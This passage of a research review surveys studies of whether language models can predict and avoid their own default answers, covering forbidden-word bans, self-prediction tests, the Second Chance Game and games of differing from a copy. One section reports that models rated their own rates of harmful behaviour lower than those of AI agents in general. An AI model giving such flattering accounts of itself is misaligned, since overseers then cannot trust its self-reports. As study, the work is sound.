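The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the rule and in 13% of the others, or about one prompt in six overall. For words that had a probability of at least 0.8 before the ban, it usually lowered the probability, but often not enough. The average drop was 0.90 when the ban worked and 0.19 when it failed. For words that started below 0.2, the ban made almost no difference when it worked and raised the probability by 0.41 when it failed, and its average effect across these words was close to zero. A ban is most useful when the word is already likely, and banning an unlikely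 word can make the model produce it.

Rana also tested whether attention explains the failures. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of the failures, but also in 93% of the successes, so this can't be what makes a ban fail. The instruction's effect appeared in roughly the last quarter of the layers. When Rana replaced the activations there with those from a run without the ban, the forbidden word became more likely in the successes and less likely in the failures, so in the failures the ban itself seems to have added to the word's activation.

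These prompts are harder than most requests to depart from a default. Once *Paris* is forbidden, there is no correct one-word answer left, whereas a story can use thousands of other names. The 44% violation rate for strong defaults therefore probably overstates how often models would fail on open-ended tasks.

### Leaving words out and finding others

Models obey a ban much more often when good alternatives exist. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 194 Italian cards from the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using the most obvious related words. Gemma 3 4B followed the rules on 34% of the cards when it wasn't given the list of forbidden words, and on 91% when it was. With the list, the model gpt-oss-20b followed them on 97% of the cards when it reasoned first and 72% when it didn't, so reasoning seems to help a model avoid listed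 words.

Bans can also work on style. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the rhetorical figure "not X but Y", which language models overuse. When Claude models wrote in Italian, a one-line instruction against the figure reduced its frequency by 72% in speeches, 70% in arguments and 48% in promotional writing, though the last result was less certain. The larger models, Sonnet and Opus, stopped using it entirely. This instruction probably succeeded where the one about clichéd names failed because it identifies a specific habit. The task is also easier, since a model can drop a rhetorical figure without replacing it.

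OpenAI has used a ban to control a default in Codex, its coding tool. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors with goblins and gremlins, and the habit spread to answers without that personality. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it added a prohibition to Codex's prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the ban also covers raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI had found these in the training data as related habits, and banning them too rules out some obvious replacements. The company gives no figures for how well the ban worked or whether the model switched to other creatures.

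Software can also enforce a ban while the model writes. In *Antislop* (2025), a program detects a forbidden phrase when it appears, goes back to where the phrase began, lowers its probability and lets the model continue from there. A strength setting allows a word such as *tapestry* when the context strongly favors it, as in an essay about tapestries. This method makes the ban more reliable, but the model still chooses the replacement.

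The replacement can be poor even when the model obeys. In the Taboo experiment, when models were told which words to avoid, people guessed the target word from 23% of their descriptions. When software blocked those words during generation, people guessed it from 38%. With about 60 guesses for each method, the gap could be due to chance, but Candussio and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes models too cautious and their descriptions too vague. People guessed the word from 85% of the descriptions that other people had written with time to think. A ban can show that a model can withhold a listed answer, but it doesn't help the model choose a varied or useful replacement.

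## Whether models can predict what they would say

A model has to estimate its usual answer before it can follow a request to avoid clichés or "choose a different approach", because such a request, unlike a ban, doesn't list the model's habits.

A model that reasons in writing can estimate its default by first drafting an answer, which it then rejects. This works better the more often the model gives its most common answer. Claude Fable 5 named mango every time it was asked for a fruit, so a single draft would probably reveal its default. But in the stories that Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected, the average model gave its most common name to only 21% of its characters, so one drafted name would match it about one time in five. The draft may also be untypical because it comes after the request for something different.

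Without a draft, a model has to rely on general knowledge of common answers, unless its network also holds usable information about the model's own tendencies. Self-prediction experiments test whether models have this information.

### Training models on their own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, introduced the test that most later studies adapt. They described a prompt to a model and asked it to predict one property of its answer, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. Then they gave the model the real prompt in a separate conversation and compared the prediction with the actual answer. They asked for a property because a model asked to predict its whole answer could ignore the hypothetical and just respond to the prompt. The model had to reply without writing out its reasoning.

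Before special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o's accuracy on new tasks rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The examples alone could explain that gain, so the researchers also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's own. GPT-3.5 predicted itself less than one point better than other models did.

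Two further tests are close to what a departure requires. One examined whether models know how their answers are distributed. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, it should predict that the second letter will be *a* 70% of the time. The training examples contained only the most likely answers. Even so, on a task of this kind, training a model on its own behaviour cut the average error in the predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. Training a different model on the same behaviour reduced the error only to 21.3 points.

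In the other test, Binder and colleagues changed the model's behaviour. They took the version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. To depart deliberately from its default, a model needs predictions that keep up with such changes, because the answer it has to avoid changes whenever the default does.

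Binder and colleagues suggest that the network works out its answer internally and then extracts the property it was asked about. For "Near the summits of Mount", it would arrive at *Fuji* and then at its second letter, *u*. That mechanism could not work for an answer hundreds of tokens long. Consistent with this, the trained models did no better than the guessing rule on long answers, when they predicted the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character.

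The failure with names is limited evidence that a model can't avoid its favourites, because the guessing rule always gives the most common name. A model that could predict only that it usually picks Elara would score no better than the rule, but it could still identify Elara as the name to avoid.

Training also gave Llama no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting its own sycophancy, the tendency to give in to users. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether challenges such as "Are you sure?" would sway it, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted this with 76.5% accuracy.

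### The dispute over privileged access

Researchers say a model has "privileged access" when it can use information about itself that an outside observer can't. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection so that it requires this access. A model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They compare what weaker definitions count as introspection to a patient reading a thermometer and correctly reporting a fever, which anyone else in the room could also have done.

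Researchers tested whether models can judge their own sampling temperature better than other models can. Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always said high after a request for a "crazy" sentence and low after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and neither judgment beat chance. This is weak evidence about defaults, because the network computes its most likely answer but not its temperature. The software applies the temperature after the network has computed its scores, so the network can detect it only from the words that come out.

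An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers comes closer. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. The survey also considers experiments that plant a concept directly in a model's internal activations, and it calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

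By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour are consistently more useful for predicting it than explanations from models in other families, even when the outside explainer is stronger. A separate group of models used the explanations to make the predictions. Part of the advantage could come from a model seeing its own reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering.

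*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, March 2026) reported an advantage in models that had not been trained in self-prediction. In one task, a model predicted a specified word of its upcoming answer, between the first and the tenth, without reasoning beforehand. Accuracy ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o scored 55.8%, which is surprising because Binder and colleagues found that even after training, GPT-4o couldn't beat the guessing rule for the third word of its answer. The two studies used different prompts, and some words are much easier to guess than others.

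Another task used ethical dilemmas with two options. Naphade and colleagues recorded a model's choices over ten runs with written reasoning, then asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. This may not require self-knowledge, because asking a model what it would decide after some thought could simply prompt a more careful answer. The researchers' analysis of Qwen3-32B points toward this explanation, since asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more widely over the text of the dilemma.

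Across four tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But two of the tasks didn't involve predicting what a model would say. In one, a model identified which of five similar questions had produced an answer, and in the other, it guessed a secret word from its own clues. The overall result therefore doesn't show how much better a model predicts its own words than other models do.

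They also trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to certain questions with arbitrary words. The model could often predict its first word when asked, although they had never trained it to make such predictions. It could do this just by answering the question as usual, which is the shortcut that Binder and colleagues tried to block. The shortcut is a flaw in a test of self-knowledge, but it could help a model that has been asked to avoid its default.

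### What models know about AI assistants in general

In *Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026), Blandfort and Pawar added a control that the earlier studies lacked: they asked models the same questions about AI agents in general. If a model has information specific to itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than its answers about AI agents do.

They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running the frontier models with and without reasoning. Nine evaluations covered behaviours such as sycophancy, discrimination and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure in each of many academic subjects. The model then predicted its rate for each subject. The score is the correlation between predicted and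 measured rates, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and about 0 for random guessing.

| Information given | Who makes the prediction, and about what | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's record in other conditions | The model, about itself | +0.19 |
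| The model's record in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | No model asked | +0.53 |

A model's direct report about itself was almost useless for predicting its behaviour. Using the exact test questions raised the correlation to +0.24, but asking about AI agents in general did at least as well, at +0.28. The +0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because averaging several predictions removes some of their noise. Blandfort and Pawar also made a fairer comparison by checking each model's answers against every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at +0.27 with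 the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models.

One could object that the models all behave alike, which would leave nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the behaviour is specific to a model with

$$1-\left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

where $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and $c$ is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. The result was about 0.04 for a test of academic knowledge, where models find the same subjects hard, and as high as 0.97 for tests of conversational agents. In the two agent tests, questions about the model itself did beat questions about AI agents in general, by +0.11 to −0.09 in one and +0.22 to +0.02 in the other. But other models' answers about themselves worked about as well there or better (+0.24 and +0.21),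 so even this gap isn't clear evidence of self-knowledge.

The one reliable effect of framing a question around the model was to make the answers more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 0.09 lower when they had the exact questions. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on the knowledge test. If this bias extends to originality, which nobody has tested, a model would underestimate how often it gives a stock answer.

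Frontier models were not measurably better than smaller models at predicting what they would say. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, their direct reports scored only 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17. Fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before fine-tuning.

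These results contradict Binder and colleagues less directly than they might seem to. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations, and they suggest that no single run of the network contains such a rate. The second letter of one answer is different, because the network computes that answer when it reads the prompt. A default fruit is also a single answer, but a habit of naming characters Elara in all kinds of stories is more like a rate, so it is probably harder for a model to report.

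### Would a changed prompt change the answer?

A model asked for something different needs some idea of what it would have said otherwise. The request is a change to the prompt, and two studies from August 2026 tested whether models can predict the effects of such changes.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. They scored each model by how much it outperformed a simple guessing rule. For example, if changes to the prompt alter a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change, but it would score zero. Most models scored above zero, though far below the maximum.

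Even strong models made simple mistakes when predicting their own answers. In one maths problem, a short misleading statement changed GPT-5.5's usual answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models predicted that the statement would not change their answer.

Another failure, by Claude Opus 4.7, is closer to the problem of defaults. Zeng and colleagues asked the model how likely its solution to a programming problem was to call a built-in function such as *max*. It estimated 92%, because *max* was the idiomatic choice. Only one of its five programs used the function, and the other four kept track of the largest value by hand. Five programs is a small sample, but if the true rate were 92%, a result this low would occur in only about one in 5,000 samples of this size. The model predicted its own behavior from what programmers usually do. The researchers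 picked this example to illustrate errors, so it doesn't show how common they are.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions then improved the overall predictive skill of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on data sources held out of training. Training on one kind of question often helped with others, but unevenly. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data didn't transfer reliably. The trained models weren't consistently better than other models at predicting their own behaviour. Qwen could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although the pairing of Qwen with GPT-OSS did show an own-model advantage on one task.

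In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real user prompts and had an AI agent edit the prompts to search for the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from *max* and *min* to *a* and *b*, the error appeared in one of 30.

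The researchers turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions and trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to answer them about their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on prompts from a different source and on an untrained task, predicting whether removing a hint would change an answer. But they only matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same conversations without any training on Qwen's behaviour. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained to predict their own behaviour and the other's, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

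For their main results, Karvonen and colleagues left out changes with no apparent reason, such as a story's main character becoming Anna instead of Sarah after a slight rewording. They report that including these cases didn't alter their conclusions. Still, most of their questions concern causes that any careful reader could find in the prompt. Binder and colleagues found that models had an advantage in predicting arbitrary details of their own short answers, where the prompt gives an outsider little information. Both findings could be right if a model's inside information helps only with such details. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, though, models needed thousands of training examples before they could use that information.

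### A shared default and a personal one

Despite this lack of self-knowledge, a model can avoid a default that nearly all models share by knowing how AI assistants usually answer. That knowledge can lead it to avoid the wrong answer when the default is particular to that model.

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 time metaphors, 50 from each of 15 models, and 146 of them did not use a river. A model that used a river in no more than half of its answers would account for at least 25 of those 146, so at most five models can have done so. The other ten or more compared time to a river in most of their answers. Any of these models could avoid its own default by knowing that most models compare time to a river, even if it had no self-knowledge.

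Claude Fable 5's own default fruit is mango. If someone asks it for a fruit that most models wouldn't name, general knowledge rules out apple but not mango, just as it wouldn't rule out gouda if the question were about cheese. It may even suggest mango, which made up 77% of the fruits other than apple in Parikh's census.

A stronger request might lead Claude Fable 5 to name a fruit other than mango by accident. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", 44% of the answers were durian and 34% rambutan. The request raised the number of different fruits from 4 to 12, but the top three still made up 84% of the answers. A model that switches from mango to durian does so because durian is a well-known unusual fruit, and it would have given the same answer if its default had been apple. By the working definition, this change isn't deliberate because it isn't aimed at the model's own default.

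General knowledge can also fail for defaults that models share, as the character names show. Elara and Elias recur across many models. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told models to avoid clichéd names, the most common name was still a recognized AI cliché in at least 17 of the 19 models they compared, although a model familiar with AI-written fiction should be able to avoid such names. This may be because Elara is a cliché mainly in text by language models, whereas people also consider the river a cliché. A model that interprets "clichéd" by human standards might avoid John and Mary but still use Elara.

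None of these studies asked a model to predict its own default and then avoid it. The Second Chance Game, in which a model has to change an answer it can't see, comes closer. GPT-5.6 Terra would be a good subject for a direct test, because Parikh found that its default fruit is mango in chat but apple in JSON. If it can predict its own answers, it should avoid mango in chat and apple in JSON, but if it has only general knowledge, it should avoid apple in both.

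## Changing an unseen answer, and differing from one's own copies

Two experiments test whether a model can both recognize its default and withhold it. In one, a model has to change an earlier answer that it can't see. In the other, it has to choose differently from a copy of itself.

### The Second Chance Game

If you retook a test knowing which questions you got wrong but not what you had answered, you could notice which answer came to mind for each of those questions and choose another. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, built a test like this for models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 3.

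Ackerman first recorded each model's answers to 447 hard science questions from the GPQA benchmark and 500 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Each set had a multiple-choice version and a short-answer version. In the game, the model saw a question again with its earlier answer blanked out and the message "Your answer was incorrect. Choose a different answer." The message appeared whether or not the earlier answer was wrong. Ackerman had recorded the answers at temperature 0 or kept only the most likely one, so the answer to avoid was the model's default.

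In another of Ackerman's experiments, models departed from their earlier answers nearly 30% of the time although nothing in the prompt gave them a reason to. The game therefore has a neutral version, with the message "Your response was lost in transmission. Choose again." If $n$ is the proportion of answers that change in the neutral version and $g$ is the proportion that change in the game, the normalized change rate is

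$$L = \frac{g-n}{1-n}$$

Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 55% in the game. The increase is 35 percentage points out of a possible 80, so $L$ is 0.35/0.80 = 0.44. A model that always changes its answer scores 1, and a model that ignores the message scores 0.

Many of the models scored above 0, and newer and larger ones tended to score higher. But even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Neither the type of question nor the answer format made a significant difference.

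### Could the models succeed without knowing their answers?

A model could raise its change rate with a strategy that uses no information about its earlier answer. Ackerman tested three such strategies on the multiple-choice questions, using 12 models or model versions for which answer probabilities were available.

A model choosing at random would correctly answer a quarter of the questions it had previously got wrong. Nearly all the models did significantly better.

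Most models picked their second choice from the original test more often than chance would predict, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did not when it reasoned first. A model that picked options it considers implausible would rarely pick its second choice.

The third strategy is to choose more randomly, which would move the model off its default by chance. This should raise the entropy of its probabilities over the options, and entropy did rise for several models, including Grok 3 and Qwen 3. For most of them, it did not rise in the neutral version, so the message that the answer was wrong probably caused the increase.

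An interim report on the experiment, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, gives figures for four models. When a model changes its answer, three options remain, so a random pick would match the second choice 33% of the time.

| Model | Changes that went to the second choice, GPQA | Same, SimpleQA | Change in entropy, GPQA | Same, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 71% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
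| GPT-4o | 44% | 73% | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Grok 3 | 71% | 61% | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 61% | +0.19 | +0.30 |

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every test on both sets of questions. The tests can't rule out noise as the explanation for the scores of Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Those two models may still have had some information about their earlier answers, since a model can have it and also become noisier.

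A model could also pass all three tests without knowing its own habits. On a factual question, its usual answer is the one that looks most likely to be true, so it can avoid that answer by rejecting the most plausible option. This would pass the tests because the second most plausible option is also the model's second choice. Ackerman might count it as success, since the game is meant to show whether models can assess their own beliefs. But the strategy wouldn't help with an arbitrary default. If Claude Fable 5 had to change its choice of fruit without seeing what it had chosen, no fruit would look more correct than the others, so it would have to know that it usually says mango.

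One could check this by telling GPT-4o that a different model's hidden answer was wrong. If GPT-4o then avoided its own usual answer just as often, its success in the original game would depend little on knowledge about itself.

Ackerman also tried a milder prompt, which said that the answer was incorrect and told the model to choose again, but didn't ask for a different answer. According to the interim report, the stronger wording raised the change rate by only 3.0 percentage points on GPQA and 4.4 on the multiple-choice SimpleQA questions. The models therefore seem to have reacted mainly to being told they were wrong. A request for a different metaphor doesn't tell the model that its first choice, such as a river, was incorrect.

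The false corrections also make failures hard to interpret. When the original answer was right, the model could comply only by choosing an answer that it probably judged false. A model that kept its answer may have been able to identify what it had said but given more weight to its own judgment than to the message.

### Confident answers were the hardest to change

Ackerman gives a rough standard for how often a model should change its answer if it can tell what it would say. Such a model should repeat its answer only by chance, when it is unsure which option it would have chosen. With four options, it would change its answer 75% of the time when completely unsure, and more often otherwise. All the models changed their answers far less than 75% of the time.

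Models were also more likely to change an answer if they had been uncertain about it in the original test. Ackerman notes that Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in another experiment with hidden answers. If models worked out their original answer and then avoided it, confident answers should be the easiest to change, because the models would be sure which answer to avoid.

A cruder process would fit the results better. Suppose the message takes about 2 points off the score of the most likely option. The runner-up then overtakes it if the lead was 1 point, but not if it was 4. A model that worked this way would have the most trouble with its strongest defaults. In Rana's experiments with forbidden words, models likewise broke the ban more often when the word had been more likely to begin with.

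Grok 3's results hint that recognizing an answer and avoiding it are separate abilities. In another of Ackerman's games, where models could pass questions to a teammate, Grok 3 sometimes passed a question but volunteered what it would have said. On short factual questions, this often matched its answer in the original test. Grok 3 could therefore produce its usual answer when it had room to write it down, yet in the Second Chance Game it did not change its short answers more often than in the neutral version.

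Even showing a model its earlier answer doesn't guarantee a change. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) examines transcripts that include a move that has just failed. Writing out the move pulled its probability towards a level that depended little on how likely the move had been before. As a result, a move the model would never have chosen became more likely, while a mistake it was already likely to make became less likely but remained possible.

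### Choosing differently from a copy

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, used a game in which the players have to avoid each other's answers. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name things in 12 categories, such as a city, a colour, a car manufacturer and a letter of the alphabet. There were three versions:

- **Free choice.** Any valid answer will do.
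- **Matching.** Another player is answering the same question at the same time, and both receive a reward only if their answers are the same.
- **Differing.** The set-up is the same, but both receive a reward only if their answers are different.

Each model answered every question 50 times in each version, always in a fresh conversation. The prompt described the other player as "another LLM". Each person took part in one version and played against other people. To discourage participants from using chatbots, the researchers disabled copying and pasting and hid instructions in the survey page.

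The table shows the agreement rates, which should be high for matching and low for differing.

| Players | Free choice | Matching | Differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model, average | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models, average | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 79% | 26% |
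| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

Models were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. They did respond to the instruction, though. For every model except Gemma 3 27B, agreement was far lower when the prompt asked for differing answers than when it asked for matching ones. These two prompts make the best comparison because they are almost identical, while the free-choice prompt is much shorter and doesn't tell the model to think thoroughly.

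Reasoning models agreed with their own copies significantly less often than other models did when they had to differ. Ballestero and colleagues count Gemma 3 27B as a reasoning model, but it wrote almost no reasoning in the differing version, where DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 900 times as many sentences. Excluding it widens the gap, since the other ten reasoning models agreed 17% of the time on average, compared with 34% for the five models without reasoning. More reasoning doesn't always help. The reasoning version of Phi-4 wrote nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-R1 and still agreed with itself 24% of the time.

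Reasoning made little difference to matching. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, where GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then settled on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option in a shuffled list.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models. Two people who each name the first unusual city they think of will rarely name the same one, because they have different memories and tastes, whereas two copies of a model have no such differences. It is therefore better to compare the 4% rate for people with the 9% rate for two different models, and that gap is much smaller.

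### Where the answers went

We can tell whether the models left their defaults from their answers, which Ballestero and colleagues report for all 16 models together. Toyota made up 92% of the answers about car manufacturers in free choice, but only 8% in the differing version. Since each model supplied about a sixteenth of the answers, at least 12 models must have gone from naming Toyota most of the time to naming it less than half the time.

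Other common answers also became much less common. Tokyo fell from 45% of the cities to 2%, and pizza fell from 53% of the foods to 5%. LeBron James remained the most common athlete but dropped from 68% to 13%. In nine of the 12 categories, a new answer became the most common.

Some of the new answers were popular too. The letter *q* rose from 10% to 33%, and teal rose from 2% to 27%. Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar each made up 17% of the cities. According to another model's classification of the reasoning texts, the models in the differing version mostly aimed for obscure answers, or for unusual answers that weren't the obvious unusual choice. They understood the task, but similar reasoning often led them to the same answers.

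The colours offer some evidence on whether models move down their usual list of answers or have separate stock answers for unusual requests. Cerulean was about three times as common as teal in free choice, but the ratio was reversed in the differing version. Removing blue alone would have left cerulean ahead, which suggests that the request created a new preference for teal. But the figures combine 16 models, and the reversal could have a simpler cause. If cerulean was the default of one or two models, those models would have avoided it, while models that usually said blue were free to move to teal or cerulean.

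These results are good evidence that models can depart from a widely shared default without being told what it is. But, as with the river, a model could avoid Toyota using only general knowledge of which answers are common.

### Why identical copies can fail even when both depart

Suppose a model's default colour is blue and its answers involve no randomness. Two copies receive the same prompt, with an instruction to give different answers. Each copy rejects blue as its usual answer and gives its second choice, teal. Both have departed from their default, but they fail the task because their answers match. If each copy predicts that the other will say teal, both move on to chartreuse and fail again. More reasoning can't help, because both copies will always reach the same conclusion.

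Ballestero and colleagues state, as a general result, that two users who run the same deterministic algorithm with the same message get the highest possible payoff in a matching game and the lowest possible in a differing game. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) makes the same point about agents that share one policy and receive the same observations.

Randomness helps, but only up to a point. If both copies draw their answers from the same distribution over $K$ options, the probability that they agree is

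$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2 = \frac{1}{K} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_k-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

The last term is never negative, so the copies agree with a probability of at least $1/K$, and they reach this minimum only by choosing evenly. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, point out that this limit applies to every model, shared prompt and temperature. It also adds up over several rounds. In one of their tasks, two agents have to collect eight objects and fail whenever they reach for the same one. In the fastest possible game, they take two objects per round, and the probability that they never collide is at most

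$$\frac{7}{8}\cdot\frac{5}{6}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \approx 0.27$$

Under the formula, copies that agree 27% of the time do about as well as copies that choose evenly among four answers. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 11% corresponds to an even choice among about nine.

The differing game therefore requires a model to leave its default and also spread its answers over many alternatives. A model that always moved to its second choice would get a perfect score in the Second Chance Game but the worst possible score in the differing game. So Gemma 3 27B's 93% could mean that the model ignored the instruction and kept its defaults, or that it replaced each default with a single new answer.

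A low agreement rate doesn't prove that a model departed from its default either. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model, for example, had a rate of 12% when it had to differ, about the same as DeepSeek-R1. But its rate in free choice was already only 27%, so it had a much weaker default to depart from. A better test would count how often each model still gives its most common free-choice answer when it has to differ.

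### Lists, temperature and different personalities

To find out whether the models lacked alternatives, Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list 100 valid answers in each category, or all of them for letters and months. Most models came close to 100 in most categories. The researchers then showed each model its list and told it to choose one item at random.

Two copies that both used this method agreed 12% of the time, less than half the 27% for the ordinary differing prompt. Two different models agreed 4% of the time. If the models had chosen evenly from identical lists, the average would have been about 2%, so their choices were still far from random. (Tests of how well models can make random choices show similar biases.)

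When one copy used the list and the other received the ordinary differing prompt, they agreed only 4% of the time, as rarely as people did. This is probably because each prompt led to its own set of favourites. It can't be because the list made the choice more random, since two copies that both used it agreed three times as often.

The list method shows that the models had enough alternatives and could use them more evenly. But the researchers devised the method and divided it into steps. In the ordinary version, a model would have to think of it on its own.

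Changing the temperature had a smaller effect. Ballestero and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures available. Agreement rose significantly in all three versions at the lowest temperature and fell slightly at the highest, though the fall could have been due to chance. Even at the highest temperature, people were better at differing than the models. A higher temperature also made the models worse at matching, as one would expect if it only adds randomness.

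The researchers also had 14 of the models answer as one of 50 human participants at a time, given that person's age, occupation and other characteristics. This moved the agreement rates closer to human ones, but models still did significantly worse than humans at differing. Pairs of different models got no better at differing.

### Does it help to know that the other player is a copy?

A model that knows it is playing against a copy has a good reason to consider its own habits, because the copy shares them. When Ballestero and colleagues told models this, the agreement rate in the version where players try to differ fell by an average of 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, though models without reasoning improved significantly. The information had a clearer effect on the models' written reasoning, which became longer and mentioned random choice more often, but most reasoning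 models' results didn't improve much.

In a different game, the same information made coordination worse. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had one player see a cat or a dog and help a partner guess which it was. The player could turn on a light for free, but the two had not agreed on what the light meant. The safe choice was to pay to remove a wall so that the partner could see the animal. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the prompt said that the partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so even a copy could not use the light to work out which animal it was.

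Hayler and colleagues conclude that the models have no consistent idea of the "natural" signal, though they behave as if they had one that a copy would share. This is another case of a model acting on a mistaken idea of its own behaviour. Newer models aren't reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option far less often than GPT-5.2 did, although more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose it more often.

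Newer models can be very good at acting differently from their copies when something distinguishes the copies. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 models on two-player games with payoff tables and told each model that its opponent was the same model. On their scale, 1 is the best possible outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the standard prediction for players who choose independently. In the game that rewarded different actions, several small open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

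Copies with identical prompts could hardly score much above 0 in that game, since the best they could do is choose evenly at random. But Sinishaw and colleagues labeled the copies Player 1 and Player 2. GPT-5.6 Luna most likely got its score by using these labels to break the tie, for example by having Player 1 take the first action and Player 2 the second. That is good coordination, but it is little evidence that the model can recognize and avoid a default of its own.

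Assigning different roles to copies of a model doesn't help unless they use them, as Yuan and colleagues found with two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. At temperature 0, the copies never managed to divide up the objects, even when one was named the leader and the other the follower. At temperature 0.7, they succeeded in 41% of games with a basic prompt and 73% when each was told to predict the other's move. Their predictions were over 90% accurate when they had to choose the same object, but only about 30% when they had to choose different ones. If both copies predict the same move and then avoid it, their predictions are wrong. The copies succeeded in 99% of games when the prompt told them to work out a division of labour from their roles and the task, without predicting each other.

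## Following instructions that contradict trained habits

A user can also say exactly how the model should depart from its default, for example by asking for advice in a single paragraph when the model usually writes a list. The model then doesn't have to work out what its default is or invent a replacement, so these requests test almost nothing but its ability to suppress the habit.

### Asking for typos and wrong answers

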